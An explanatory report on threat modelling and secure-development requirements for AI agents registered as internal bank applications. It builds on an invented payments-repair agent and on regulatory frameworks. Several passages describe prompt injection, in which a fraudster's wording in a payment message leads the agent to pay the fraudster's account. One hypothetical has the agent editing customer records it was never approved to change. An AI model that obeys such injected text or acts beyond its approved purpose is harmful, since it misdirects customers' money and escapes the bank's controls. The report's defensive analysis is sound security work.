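# Threat modelling and secure development requirements for AI agents used as internal bank applications

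## What an AI agent is and what a threat model is

Banks write much of the software their staff use. Before such a program goes into production, it passes through a fixed series of security steps called the secure development lifecycle. In threat modelling, one of the early steps, the people who build the system work out what could go wrong and what they will do about each danger. The method was developed for conventional programs. An AI agent, which runs on a language model and takes actions in other systems, can go through the same process as an internal application. An internal application is an item in the bank's software inventory with a named owner and a risk rating. Interest in treating agents this way is growing, and the Financial Stability Board (FSB), a global standard setter, gave that interest as one reason for strengthening its recommendations on agents in October 2026, according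 to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*.

### How an agent works

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses, step by step, which tools to call to reach a goal set by a person or another program. The model itself only takes in text and produces text. The rest of the agent is an ordinary program that gathers text for the model to read and carries out some of what the model writes.

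The model receives text from several sources as one long input. Developers write the system prompt, a standing block of instructions about the agent's role and rules, which the program gives the model at every step. The user adds a task. Retrieval adds documents found by a search, such as a page of a procedures manual. Memory adds notes that the program saved during earlier work.

A tool is a function that the agent can call, such as one that queries a database, sends an email or releases a payment. Developers give the model a written description of each tool's name, purpose and arguments. *Building effective agents*, a guide by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, explains that a model calls a tool by including a structured request in its response. Because the surrounding program then runs the function, rather than the model itself, developers can place a check between the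 request and its execution.

The whole runs as a loop:

1. The program assembles the input from the system prompt, the task, any retrieved documents and memory, and a record of the steps so far.
2. The model produces either a final answer or a request for a tool.
3. If it is a request, the program runs the tool and adds the result to the record.
4. The model reads the longer record and produces its next output, until it gives a final answer, pauses for a person or reaches a stopping condition such as a maximum number of rounds.

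*Bridging AI and Software Security* (2025) describes a banking assistant with tools to check a balance, transfer funds, verify an identity and fetch an account's transaction history. Its system prompt forbids transfers above $10,000 without two-factor authentication and requires identity verification above $5,000. These rules are instructions to the model, which will probably follow them most of the time. The transfer function also takes an authentication token as an argument. If the developers write code in that function to reject missing or invalid tokens, the check applies regardless of the model's output.

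Tool design also affects how often the model makes mistakes. Anthropic's engineers built a coding agent that misused relative file paths after it had moved out of its starting directory. They changed the tool to accept only absolute paths, and the mistakes stopped. A tool's description and arguments are therefore part of the design that a security reviewer assesses, along with its code.

### How an agent differs from a conventional program

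In a conventional payments program, a developer writes every branch. If the account number fails its check, the program looks up the customer. If the lookup returns exactly one match, the program substitutes that customer's account number; otherwise, it puts the payment in a clerk's queue. Anthropic's guide for businesses, *Building Effective AI Agents*, contrasts agents with traditional automation, where a script maps every step in advance.

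Putting a language model into such a script does not make it an agent. Anthropic calls a system a "workflow" if predefined code paths connect the models and tools, and an "agent" if the model directs its own process and tool use. For example, a program is a workflow if it always sends an incoming message to a model for classification, then looks up the customer, then asks a clerk.

An AI agent is harder to review than a conventional program because the condition on which it picks its next tool is not written in the source code. That condition depends on the model's numerical parameters and the text in its context at the time, and no reviewer can read it from them. The number of possible paths does not explain the difference. An agent with *k* tools and at most *n* calls has *k* + *k*² + … + *k*ⁿ possible sequences of calls, which is about 73 million for six tools and ten calls, before counting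 the different arguments each call can carry. A conventional program with thirty independent yes-or-no branches has over a billion paths, yet banks routinely approve such programs because a reviewer can check each condition in the source code without following every path.

Anthropic recommends the simplest design that does the job, with workflows for tasks where predictability matters and agents for tasks where nobody can foresee the number of steps or hardcode a path. It also warns that agents' errors can compound. If each step were right 99% of the time and the steps were independent, a ten-step task would succeed about 90% of the time and a twenty-step task about 82%. Real agents can do better than this because a tool result can expose an earlier mistake, or worse because an unnoticed mistake can spoil every step after it.

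TechInformed's *FSB calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026) reports that the FSB's June 2026 draft describes agentic AI as autonomous systems that can plan, reason and execute complex high-level goals independently. Because this definition depends on independence, a system that asks a clerk before every payment might fall outside it. For threat modelling, the narrower question of what chooses the next step is more useful, because it shows the reviewer where the source code no longer determines what happens.

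### The four questions of threat modelling

A threat model is a structured account of a system, what can go wrong in it, and what its builders do about each danger. Most current methods follow four questions that Tufts University traces to the book *Threat Modeling: Designing for Security* by the security engineer Adam Shostack. The team asks what it is working on, what can go wrong, what it will do about each danger, and whether it did a good job.

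The last question has two wordings. Shostack (2024), in *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, keeps "a good job", while the Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, from a group of practitioners who adopted the questions in 2020, has "a good enough job". The second suits a bank better because no control removes every danger, and a named person has to accept the risk that remains. According to the Manifesto, the threats identified should inform later decisions in design, development, testing and operation.

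Answering the first question requires an inventory. A University of Wisconsin course chapter lists its contents as the users, the active components, the data and the trust boundaries. Identifying assets and threat actors then helps to decide which parts deserve the most work. An asset is anything whose loss or misuse would hurt the bank or its customers, such as money, customer records or the ability to make payments. A threat actor is a person or group who might cause that harm, such as a fraud ring or a clerk who wants to steal.

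In *Cyber Threat Modeling for Protecting the Crown Jewels*, Alevizos and Stavrou (2022) examine threat modelling in financial institutions. They find the usual rating of assets from negligible to high too coarse, because it does not pick out the few mission-critical ones, the "crown jewels". These draw attackers with more money, skill and determination, so dividing attackers only into insiders and outsiders does little to help a bank identify who might target it. Alevizos and Stavrou also criticise the habit of starting with a checklist of mandatory controls and marking each as present or absent. In their case study, an established risk method produced a high compliance ratio, but in their view this did not amount to a secure system. One case cannot show how common that gap is, but it is a reason to check the evidence behind a completed threat model.

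### Data-flow diagrams, trust boundaries and STRIDE

Modellers usually answer "what are we working on?" with a data-flow diagram, which shows a system's processes, data stores and outside parties, and the data that moves between them. Microsoft's *Threat modeling from the front lines* (2012) names the same four elements. In a wire transfer, a customer (an outside party) sends an instruction to a payment service (a process), which reads the account ledger (a data store) and sends a message to another bank (a second outside party).

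The drawing also includes trust boundaries, which are lines where data passes between parts that the bank trusts to different degrees. The customer's instruction crosses one on its way into the payment service, so the service checks who sent it and whether the amount is valid. *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (2026) applies this idea to a healthcare system built on a language model. It divides the system into eight zones, including the user, external resources, the orchestrating program and the interaction with the model. It treats every flow between zones as a potential attack path and assumes that flows within a zone are secure, because the parts there trust each other.

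That assumption saves reviewers a great deal of work because they can concentrate on boundary crossings, but it also makes the result depend on where they draw the boundaries. For example, Alevizos and Stavrou describe how banks long guarded the edge of their network and trusted whatever was inside, a defence that an attacker can bypass by tricking one employee with a fraudulent email.

To answer "what can go wrong?", many teams use STRIDE, a checklist of six threat types that Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg introduced in 1999. Microsoft used to have people brainstorm threats from a diagram, but found that they did much better with some structure. Microsoft's *Threat modeling framework* describes a version of STRIDE in which the modeller checks each element of the diagram, and its interactions, for every type of threat. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling* explains that each type corresponds to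 a security property the system should have.

| Threat type | Property at stake | Meaning | Banking example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication | Posing as someone or something else | A fraudster sends a payment order in the name of a company's treasurer |
| Tampering | Integrity | Changing data or code without permission | An insider alters the account number on a queued payment |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | Denying an action | A clerk denies approving a transfer, and the log shows only a shared login |
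| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | Showing data to someone without permission to see it | A support screen displays another customer's balance |
| Denial of service | Availability | Making a service slow or unusable | A flood of bogus messages delays payments past the daily cut-off |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorisation | Gaining powers beyond one's permissions | A clerk with read-only access finds a way to release payments |

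Repudiation is the least intuitive of the six. Rose-Hulman's *STRIDE*, which takes its definitions from Shostack's book, notes that a denial can be honest as well as false, so the designer has to decide what evidence the system keeps. Alevizos and Stavrou stress that the list is for finding attacks, and that sorting them under the right letter matters much less. The method works well enough for banking systems. *ISADM* (2025) uses Microsoft's modelling software to apply STRIDE to the data-flow diagrams of a standard banking system, and lists six outside parties under spoofing alone.

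### The payments-repair agent

The payments-repair agent is an invented example, and its figures are assumptions, not data from a particular bank. Its job is to repair payments that fail because a detail is wrong, such as an account number with a missing digit. Payments staff ordinarily do this by finding the correct detail and sending the payment again.

| Part | In the payments-repair agent |
|---|---|
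| Users | The bank's payments staff |
| Workload | 2,000 failed payments a day |
| System prompt | The bank's instructions for repairing payments, including the $10,000 limit |
| Retrieved documents | Pages from the bank's payments manual |
| Memory | Notes on earlier corrections |
| Tools that read | Messages from other banks; customer records; payment records |
| Tools that act | Propose corrected details; release a corrected payment; send a case to a clerk |
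| Authority | Release of corrected payments below $10,000; a clerk decides on all others |

Suppose a $4,200 payment to a supplier fails. The agent reads the receiving bank's message, which gives an invalid account number as the reason. It looks up the payment record, finds three earlier payments to the same supplier with one more digit in the account number, proposes that number and releases the payment. If the amount had been $18,000, it would have sent the proposal to a clerk instead. The code does not prescribe this sequence of steps, so in the next case the agent may look at the customer record first or read the message twice.

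An agent's power to release money matters more to the risk than the sophistication of its model. The US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a federal bank supervisor, takes this position in the framework it issued to its examiners in November 2026. The OCC considers an agent's purpose in terms of the actions it may execute, and observes that a simple rules-based agent with authority to initiate transactions could present more risk than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafting. *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026), a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, names payment agents among the higher-consequence uses that may draw closer attention from examiners.

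The $10,000 limit applies only to individual payments, and the specification sets no daily limit. If all 2,000 payments on one day were just below $10,000, the agent could release almost $20 million without a clerk seeing any of them. A real day's total would be far lower, since many failed payments are small and others are large enough to go to a clerk. The specification also places the limit in the system prompt and leaves open whether code in the release tool enforces it too.

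A security team could easily diagram this system, with the other banks as outside parties, the customer and payment records as data stores, and the agent as a process with a login, an owner and a list of functions it may call. The difficulties are inside that process, where messages from outsiders enter the same input as the bank's own instructions. A sentence in one of those messages may steer the model, an attack that security researchers call prompt injection. Application security ordinarily assumes that source code determines what a program can do next, that data is not treated as instructions, that a program uses its permissions only for the purpose its owner approved, and that the version in production behaves like the version that passed its tests. Which of these assumptions hold for the payments-repair agent?

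## Application, model or employee: how a bank classifies an agent

Banks already govern software, statistical models and staff, and the payments-repair agent resembles all three. It runs on the bank's servers as a program, its choices come from a language model, and it does work that clerks used to do. The category a bank registers it under determines which controls apply by default, and therefore which assumptions anyone checks.

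| Category | Controls it triggers | What the bank tries to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Application | Security review, access control, change control | That nobody can make the software do something its owner did not permit |
| Model | Independent validation, performance monitoring | That the outputs are accurate enough for their use |
| Employee or quasi-employee | Supervision, access by role, conduct rules | That the worker stays within the role and uses good judgement |

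### The agent as an application

As an internal application, the payments-repair agent gets a security review before deployment. After that, it is subject to change control, which means someone must approve each change before it reaches production. These steps catch many problems. A reviewer who reads the payment-release tool's code will see whether it rejects payments of $10,000 or more, or whether the limit exists only in the system prompt. The reviewer can also check that the agent's login gives access only to the records it needs.

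Suppose the code is sound but the agent still makes a bad repair. A customer's $4,200 payment to Norfield Ltd fails, and the agent repairs it with the account number of Norfield Services, another company the customer pays. The login is valid, the amount is below the limit, the account exists and the log is complete. The money goes to the wrong company even though every security control has worked. A security review can establish who may use the release tool and for how much, but not how often the agent will pick the right payee, because no line of code determines that choice.

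Ordinary technical monitoring would not help either. According to National Law Review, the OCC recognises in its November framework that an AI system can run normally in the technical sense while taking harmful actions.

### The agent as a model

Banks use model risk management to validate and monitor quantitative models such as credit scores. Someone independent of the developers checks whether the method is sound and compares its outputs with what happened. For the payments-repair agent, a validator could take 5,000 old failed payments whose correct details the bank now knows, hide those details from the agent and count how many payments it repairs correctly. If it gets 99% right and releases 1,500 payments a day without a clerk, the bank should expect about 15 wrong releases a day. That estimate gives the payments manager a basis for deciding whether the errors are tolerable, which the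 security review did not.

The estimate assumes that future failed payments will resemble the 5,000 old ones, which is reasonable for honest typing errors but not for fraud. If one ordinary message in 10,000 contains wording that misleads the agent, the validator will probably not see it, but a fraudster who discovers the wording can put it in every message. An accuracy score also covers only part of what the agent does. If the agent proposes the correct account number and then calls the release tool twice, it pays the supplier twice, but its accuracy score does not fall.

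US supervisors have taken agents out of the model category. Banks had followed joint guidance from the OCC and the Federal Reserve since 2011. On 17 April 2026 the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced it with new guidance, issued as OCC Bulletin 2026-13 and Federal Reserve letter SR 26-2. The OCC's bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026), defines a model as a "complex quantitative method, system, or approach" that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn input data into quantitative estimates. The definition excludes simple arithmetic, such as a spreadsheet sum, and deterministic rule-based software with no such theory behind it.

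The payments-repair agent fits this definition badly. Its language model is statistical, but a supplier's account number or the release of a payment is not a quantitative estimate like a probability of default. The agent is not deterministic rule-based software either. Banks do not have to settle the point, because the agencies state that generative and agentic AI models are "novel and rapidly evolving" and therefore outside the guidance. The guidance would presumably still cover a conventional fraud-scoring model that the agent uses through a tool, even though it excludes the agent itself.

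The exclusion has limited effect because the guidance itself is not binding. The OCC says that the guidance sets no enforceable standards, that supervisors will not criticize a bank for departing from it, and that it is most relevant to banks with over $30 billion in assets. The guidance does not stop a bank from validating an agent voluntarily. In April, the agencies said they planned to issue a request for information "in the near future" on banks' use of AI, including agents.

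Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said on 1 May that she expects "other risk-management and governance practices" to support the adoption of agents, according to Law360's *OCC Says AI Presents A Double-Edged Sword To Banks*. An opinion piece in American Banker, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, complains that bankers now have to sort out agentic AI for themselves. The two are compatible, because the bank still has to manage the risk but the April guidance gives it no method for doing so.

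Other countries set the scope of their rules differently. In the United Kingdom, the Prudential Regulation Authority's statement on model risk, SS1/23, took effect in May 2024 for banks with approval to use internal models for their capital requirements. Its definition of a model allows qualitative outputs, which makes it harder to argue that a language model falls outside the definition. The Monetary Authority of Singapore avoided the question of what counts as a model by proposing guidelines in November 2025 on AI risk management for all financial institutions, which expressly include AI agents.

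### The agent as an employee

Banks have long managed clerks, whose judgement they also cannot check by reading source code, by giving each one a role, a payment limit and a supervisor. In a June 2026 draft report, the FSB suggested that firms "can also consider" adapting their human-resources controls to treat agents as "synthetic employees", according to Khaleej Times' *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026).

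Some of these controls transfer well to the payments-repair agent. Suppose a supervisor checks a random 50 of its 1,500 daily releases. If 15 of the 1,500 are wrong each day, the supervisor has about a 40% chance of finding at least one on any given day, and a better than 90% chance within five days. The Norfield error, which passed every security control, is the kind of mistake that such a check finds. Role-based access transfers too, since the bank can give the agent a payments clerk's permissions but not a manager's.

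Conduct rules are harder to transfer to an agent. A clerk knows that breaking them may lead to dismissal, and understands without a written rule that an instruction to clear the queue before the cut-off does not permit guessing account numbers. The bank can put a rule against guessing and a warning about breaking rules in the agent's system prompt, but it has no comparable reason to expect them to work.

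Scale is another difference. The agent repairs 2,000 payments a day, which is the work of 40 clerks if each repairs 50. A clerk who misreads a new procedure gets at most 50 payments wrong by evening, and a colleague may notice, whereas the same mistake by the agent can affect all 2,000. If the bank supervises the agent as it would 40 people, whose errors are mostly unrelated, it will underestimate how many payments can go wrong in a day.

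Classifying an agent as an employee may also make it less clear who is responsible for its actions. A bank cannot discipline a program for a careless release as it would a clerk, so a person has to answer for everything the agent sends.

JPMorganChase, the largest US bank, objected to the "synthetic employees" framing in July, and the FSB removed it from the final report of 15 October 2026. CNA reports that the final version instead says firms should recognise that AI agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret goals in unexpected ways. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) reports that the final version also says an agent's actions and capabilities can change over time, especially when it gets new tools or prompts. Reports in October described the deleted passage as guidance that firms "should" treat AI as synthetic employees, which is stronger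 than the June wording. The FSB dropped an optional analogy from a set of non-binding practices but kept the controls that the analogy was meant to justify, such as human approval for higher-risk actions.

### The OCC's examiner framework

On 4 November 2026 the OCC issued Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence* (2026), along with a framework for its examiners. "Super intelligence" is the US administration's term for AI, regardless of how capable a system is. This was the first AI-specific framework from a federal bank regulator, according to Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026). It covers the generative and agentic systems that the April guidance had left out.

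The OCC tells examiners to look at what an agent adds to the operational, compliance and credit risks that the bank already manages, rather than treat AI as a separate risk category. It does not choose between application, model and employee. The framework has sixteen components under six pillars, and a few components appear under more than one. The questions in the last column apply the pillars to the payments-repair agent.

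| Pillar | Components | For the payments-repair agent |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Defined purpose and permitted use | Which details may it correct, and which payments may it release? |
| Risk | Risk classification and criticality assessment | What does a wrong release cost, and can the bank get the money back? |
| Control | Human involvement; model risk management; data governance; privacy; compliance; cybersecurity | What prevents a release of $10,000 or more? |
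| Oversight | Governance and accountability; human involvement; performance monitoring; reporting and transparency | Who watches the releases, and who answers for them? |
| Resilience | Operational resilience; cybersecurity | Can clerks take over 2,000 cases if the bank switches it off? |
| Assurance | Testing; documentation and auditability; third-party and vendor risk; internal audit and independent challenge | What evidence shows that the limit still works? |

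This list includes controls from all three categories. Secure development and access management fall under cybersecurity. Model risk management has its own component, though Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) describes only "certain" model risk management principles as instructive for agents. Supervision falls under human involvement and accountability.

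The component on purpose is the most useful for someone writing an inventory entry. The OCC, as quoted by Mayer Brown, suggests that a bank state an agent's boundaries "in terms that can be tested rather than as a general capability description". For example, a bank can test the boundary "Changes only the account number, and only to one that this customer has paid in the past year", but not "Repairs failed payments accurately". The testable boundary would still allow the Norfield error, because the customer had paid both companies, so the owner would have to add that the payee's name must match. Finding this gap while writing the entry takes much less work than finding it after a release.

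A precise statement of purpose also lets the bank recognise when the agent exceeds it. Suppose the agent notices a misspelled address in a customer's record and finds a way to correct it. The correction is right and helps the customer, but nobody approved the agent to edit customer records. Crowell & Moring's *OCC’s AI Examiner Framework* (2026) explains that, under the framework, examiners may treat such an action as a control failure even when the result looks reasonable.

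According to the OCC, how much control an agent needs depends on what could happen if it fails or is misused. The framework illustrates this with four tiers, which Crowell & Moring describe with examples.

| Tier | Illustrative profile | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1: Critical | Acts directly with full or partial autonomy; hard or impossible to reverse; high financial or customer impact | Autonomous payment agent; real-time credit decisions; release of fraud holds |
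| 2: High | Acts directly or weighs heavily in decisions; a person monitors and can intervene; moderate to high impact | AI-assisted underwriting; messages to customers that an agent initiates; handling of money-laundering alerts |
| 3: Moderate | Supports decisions; a person must approve; reversible; limited data sensitivity | Summaries of internal documents for credit memos; research with an agent's help |
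| 4: Low | No direct action; full human control; no exposure of customer or financial data | Internal productivity tools; general questions from staff |

The payments-repair agent looks like a Tier 1 system. It releases money without a clerk, and a bank may not recover a payment once the wrong recipient has spent it. The financial impact could be high even though each release is below $10,000, because the agent has no daily limit and losses could add up.

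If a clerk had to approve each payment before it was released, the agent would match one part of the Tier 3 profile, mandatory approval. But it would still read customers' payment records, and approved payments would be no easier to reverse, so Tier 2 seems the better fit. Two banks could reasonably disagree, because the OCC prescribes neither a scoring formula nor a fixed set of controls for each tier, as Greenberg Traurig notes.

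Internal tools can also have different ratings, and some can rank as high as tools that write to customers. The OCC puts general coding assistance in Tier 4, but assistance with changes to internal code or data access in Tier 2.

The framework creates no new requirements. It mostly describes what a bank "may" or "could" do, and the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. Departing from it is not enough for examiners to issue a "matter requiring attention", a formal finding that requires a bank to correct something. Under an OCC and FDIC rule that took effect on 2 November 2026, such a finding needs an actual violation of banking or banking-related law, or an imprudent practice that meets the rule's criteria for material financial risk. If the payments-repair agent's limit exists only in its system prompt, an examiner could raise this as a concern straight away. To make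 it a formal finding without a legal violation, the examiner would have to show that the practice meets those criteria.

The framework also applies only to institutions the OCC supervises, which are national banks, federal savings associations, and the federal branches and agencies of foreign banks. State-chartered banks have other supervisors. Crowell & Moring note that the Conference of State Bank Supervisors published its own AI framework in September.

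### Whether existing frameworks are enough

JPMorganChase holds that banks can govern agents by adapting their existing frameworks, and the OCC has built its examiner framework on the same premise. The American Bankers Association, the industry's trade body, went further in October 2025, telling the White House that existing rules already cover nearly all the risks of AI (ABA Banking Journal, *ABA makes recommendations for AI policy, regulatory reform*, 2025). FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, and the Linux Foundation disagree, claiming in a September 2026 report that traditional risk frameworks are unequipped for agents.

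There is a good argument for adapting existing controls. A bank's legal obligations concern the payment, and they are the same whether a clerk, a script or an agent chose the account number. The bank also has controls that work however the choice was made. A release limit caps the loss from a bad decision, and reconciliation, in which staff compare the payments sent with the payments due, finds wrong transfers. A separate regime for AI would need its own committee and owners, who would probably know less about payments than the people who run payments now. It could also impose duplicate or inconsistent demands, as the bankers' association fears.

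Current practice seems to support this too. Mondaq's *The FSB's Sound Practices For Responsible AI Adoption* says the FSB's twelve practices distil what leading institutions already do, and the practices build AI governance into existing structures. This is evidence that large firms find adaptation workable. It is weaker evidence that adaptation prevents losses, because there is no comparison group. Waiting for something better also has drawbacks, because many firms are already adopting agents. In a Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance survey cited by Khaleej Times, 52% of financial-sector respondents reported active adoption, although more than half of those were still running pilots.

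The bankers' association cited the guidance on model risk management to show that existing rules cover AI, but less than six months later the agencies excluded agents from that guidance. The association had also asked for an update to the guidance, which it said predated recent technology. This shows how a bank can believe that a framework covers its agent when the body that issued it disagrees.

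The best argument for the FINOS position is that an attack can get past all the frameworks even when every team applies its own correctly. Suppose a bank applies all of them to the payments-repair agent. Security staff approve the release tool because only the agent's login can use it. Validators approve the agent's accuracy on 5,000 old payments. The payments manager approves the $10,000 limit and the daily sample. Then a fraudster sends a message whose wording leads the agent to put the fraudster's account number on a $9,000 payment. The login is the right one, the old payments contained no such message, the amount is below the limit, and the supervisor's sample will probably miss a single bad release among 1,500.

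Adding questions to each team's form might not fix this. According to National Law Review's summary, the OCC acknowledges that controls designed for traditional technologies may not adequately address the risks of agents, and that conventional validation may fall short for systems whose outputs vary and whose underlying models change.

On balance, the case for adapting an existing framework is stronger for governance than for technique. Ownership, inventory, limits of authority and escalation carry over to the payments-repair agent with modest changes. Whether anyone can reliably stop an outsider's text from steering the agent is a technical question that renaming the framework would not answer. An existing framework can still cope with an unsolved technical problem if its reviewers can notice it and either refuse approval or approve the agent only without its release tool. The fraud example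 is dangerous because nobody had a reason to refuse approval.

For a bank that has to register the payments-repair agent today, "internal application" is the most practical category, because the inventory entry can include the other controls. It can require the validators to test the agent's accuracy and the payments manager to check a sample each day. It should also name one person to review the whole path from incoming message to released payment, because none of the three teams would do that by default.

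## What the secure development lifecycle requires of an internal application

Once a bank registers the payments-repair agent as an internal application, its developers must take it through the secure development lifecycle. Banks divide the lifecycle differently, but ten stages cover most versions: inventory and risk rating, security requirements, threat model, secure coding and code review, dependency checks, security testing, deployment review, change control, monitoring, and retirement.

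Each stage leaves a record that somebody signs or owns. FINOS's *SDLC Common Controls Catalog* (2025), an early draft list of risks and controls for regulated software, lists clear evidence of compliance as one purpose of the controls, alongside quality and security. The people who approve an application rarely read its code, so they depend on these records, which in turn depend on assumptions about how software behaves.

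### The rules behind the lifecycle

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1774* (2024) contains the most detailed binding rules. It supplies the technical detail for the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), the EU's law on technology risk in finance, and applies directly in every member state.

New York's cybersecurity regulation, 23 NYCRR Part 500, applies to companies licensed by the state's Department of Financial Services. Section 500.8 requires each company to have written procedures, guidelines and standards for developing in-house applications securely, and its chief information security officer must review and update them at least once a year, according to The Art of Service's *NY DFS 23 NYCRR 500 §500.8*. An earlier wording, reproduced in Proteus Cyber's *Section 500.08*, required only periodic review. The section does not prescribe what the standards contain, so the bank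 sets most of the detail itself.

US federal regulators rely on guidance. In August 2024, the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC), which coordinates their examinations, issued a booklet on development, acquisition and maintenance to replace one from 2004. The OCC's bulletin announcing it, *FFIEC Information Technology Examination Handbook* (2024), says the booklet's procedures help examiners evaluate a bank's controls over the systems it builds, buys and maintains. The booklet discusses project management, the development lifecycle and supply chain risk, but imposes no new requirements. Examinations may change further. FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* reports that the FDIC has asked how its examiners can tell unsafe adoption of technology from "appropriately controlled experimentation".

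The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) also uses guidance. Its *Technology Risk Management Guidelines* (2021) are not law, but MAS considers how well a bank observes their spirit when supervising it. MAS also issues binding notices, and in 2026 it proposed amendments that would require an inventory of open-source and third-party components and a risk assessment that models AI-enabled threats, according to Crowe's *Singapore MAS Proposes to Amend Notices* (2026). MAS proposed AI guidelines in November 2025 and finalised them on 7 October 2026, and their lifecycle controls take effect two years later, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Monetary Authority of Singapore published AI risk management operationalisation handbook*.

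The US standards agency, NIST, publishes the Secure Software Development Framework, SP 800-218, which is voluntary for banks. The framework lists threat modelling among the ways to assess a design's security risk. A companion profile for generative AI, SP 800-218A, adds threats specific to models, such as poisoned training data and malicious content in a model's inputs. The profile covers building a model and integrating it into other software, but not operating the resulting system.

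| Text | Status | Does it name threat modelling? |
|---|---|---|
| FFIEC booklet (2024) | Guidance for US examiners | Not in the OCC's summary of it |
| 23 NYCRR 500.8 | Binding on companies that New York's financial regulator licenses | No |
| Delegated Regulation 2024/1774 | Binding on EU financial firms | Not in its articles on projects, development and change |
| MAS guidelines (2021) | Guidance that MAS considers in supervision | Not in the chapters on development, which call for an assessment of "potential threats" |
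| NIST SP 800-218 (2022) | Voluntary | Yes |
| NIST SP 800-218A (2024) | Voluntary | Yes, with threats specific to AI models |

A bank could therefore comply with the EU's development rules without a document called a threat model, but it would still need most of what a threat model contains. The European Commission requires banks to keep records of their systems and data flows, identify threats and vulnerabilities, choose measures against them, and monitor whether those measures work. These duties closely match the four questions of threat modelling. The main difference is that a bank can meet them with documents from separate teams, and nobody has to read those documents together.

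### From the inventory to the threat model

The first record is the inventory entry, which in the EU must list each asset's identifier, location, classification, owner, supported business functions, recovery requirements, links to other assets and any exposure to outside networks. It is accompanied by a risk rating, based on the harm to the bank if the asset or its data leaked, were changed without permission or became unavailable. The owner usually signs both.

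This stage assumes that someone can list what an application does and what it connects to before it runs. The payments-repair agent's connections are easy to list, because it has six tools and each reaches a known system. Its exposure is harder to record. An outsider who can get a payment message sent through another bank can put text into the model's input, even if the agent runs on a closed network and its owner could truthfully write that it has no internet connection.

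A payments team that builds its own agent must still follow the lifecycle. The EU's development rules also cover systems that users build outside the IT function, although banks may apply them according to risk. MAS asks banks to assess, test and approve such tools before use. These requirements matter more for agents than for older office tools because staff may be able to build an agent by writing instructions in ordinary English.

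Lloyds Banking Group, a large UK bank, keeps its agents in an internal marketplace. Kirsty Montignani, the bank's head of security data and AI, called it "a single pane of glass for all agents" at a London conference on 4 June 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe*. Other teams can find, reuse and build on agents there, according to Financial IT's *Lloyds Banking Group Unveils Envoy*. An agent's risk rating may become wrong when a second team uses the agent for something else, so the inventory entry for a shared agent should list every team that uses it and for what.

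The next record is the list of security requirements. MAS expects it to cover at least access control, authentication, authorisation, data integrity and confidentiality, activity logs, security events and exception handling. In the EU, the relevant business function and the asset's owner approve the security requirements. The payments manager would therefore share responsibility for the payments-repair agent's requirements with the agent's owner, unless the manager is also the owner.

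An agent's security requirements, like its stated purpose, should be testable. A test of "The release tool rejects any payment of $10,000 or more" has a clear pass or fail result. For "The agent ignores instructions in messages from other banks", a tester can only try some messages and count how many mislead the agent. The bank could rewrite this requirement as a target failure rate, which would better reflect what testing can show, but someone would have to decide how many payments it is acceptable for the agent to be misled on.

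Each threat that the team decides to prevent becomes a requirement. Suppose the team finds that a message from another bank could lead the agent to substitute a fraudster's account number. The team then requires the release tool to reject any account that the customer has not paid before. A developer writes the check, and a tester tries to release a payment to such an account. MAS asks banks to trace each requirement to its test cases, so that a reviewer can start from any threat and find the matching test result.

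The application's owner and a security architect usually sign the threat model. MAS also recommends that security specialists review the design before anyone builds it. Both the threat model and the review rely on a diagram of the system to show what can influence what. An ordinary diagram of the payments-repair agent would not show that other banks' messages share an input with the bank's instructions, unless the modeller also drew the inside of the agent.

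Threat modelling takes expert time, and large banks have many applications. JPMorganChase has built an AI Threat Modeling Co-Pilot, which suggests threats and controls to its architects and developers early in a project. The bank's *Revolutionizing Threat Modeling with AI* (2025) describes the tool as combining generative AI with expert feedback, security frameworks and industry practice. The bank claims the tool has made its threat modelling 20% more efficient and found an average of nine additional novel threats per model.

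Both figures come from the bank, which does not explain how it measured efficiency or what counts as a novel threat. If a threat model takes 20 hours, a 20% saving is four hours. Checking nine more threats at half an hour each would take four and a half hours, so there would be no saving if the bank left that time out of its figure. The bank also does not report how many of the nine led to a design change. The co-pilot may still be useful for reviewing agents, since a developer who has never heard of prompt injection could learn about it from the tool's list. The developer would have to decide whether the proposed control works.

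### Code, components and tests

Code review produces a list of defects, a plan for fixing them and a record of the reviewer's approval. The European Commission requires static testing, which examines the code without running it, and dynamic testing, which examines it while it runs. The bank must then monitor whether developers carry out the plan for fixing defects. MAS wants major defects fixed before production, and recommends that no single person be able to develop code, compile it and move it from one environment to another.

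The secure development lifecycle is based on the assumption that reviewed code determines an application's behaviour. This holds for the payments-repair agent's six tools and the program that runs its loop, but not for when the agent chooses to call each tool. The system prompt influences that choice, but a code scanner will not detect poor wording in the prompt, and some banks may store the prompt outside the reviewed code.

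Lloyds narrows this gap by limiting what an agent can call. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Montignani advised banks to sign every tool, so that an agent can call only the intended one and cannot create its own tools or skills. A digital signature lets the system detect whether someone has replaced or altered a tool since its approval. This would limit the payments-repair agent to actions in reviewed code, but the agent could still use the genuine release tool to pay the wrong company.

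Most applications include code from outside the bank. A dependency check lists these components with their versions and compares them with published vulnerabilities. The development team usually owns the list, and security staff approve any exceptions. In the EU, banks must track the third-party libraries in services that support critical or important functions, and scan the underlying assets for vulnerabilities at least weekly. They must also analyse and test outside source code before deployment, where feasible.

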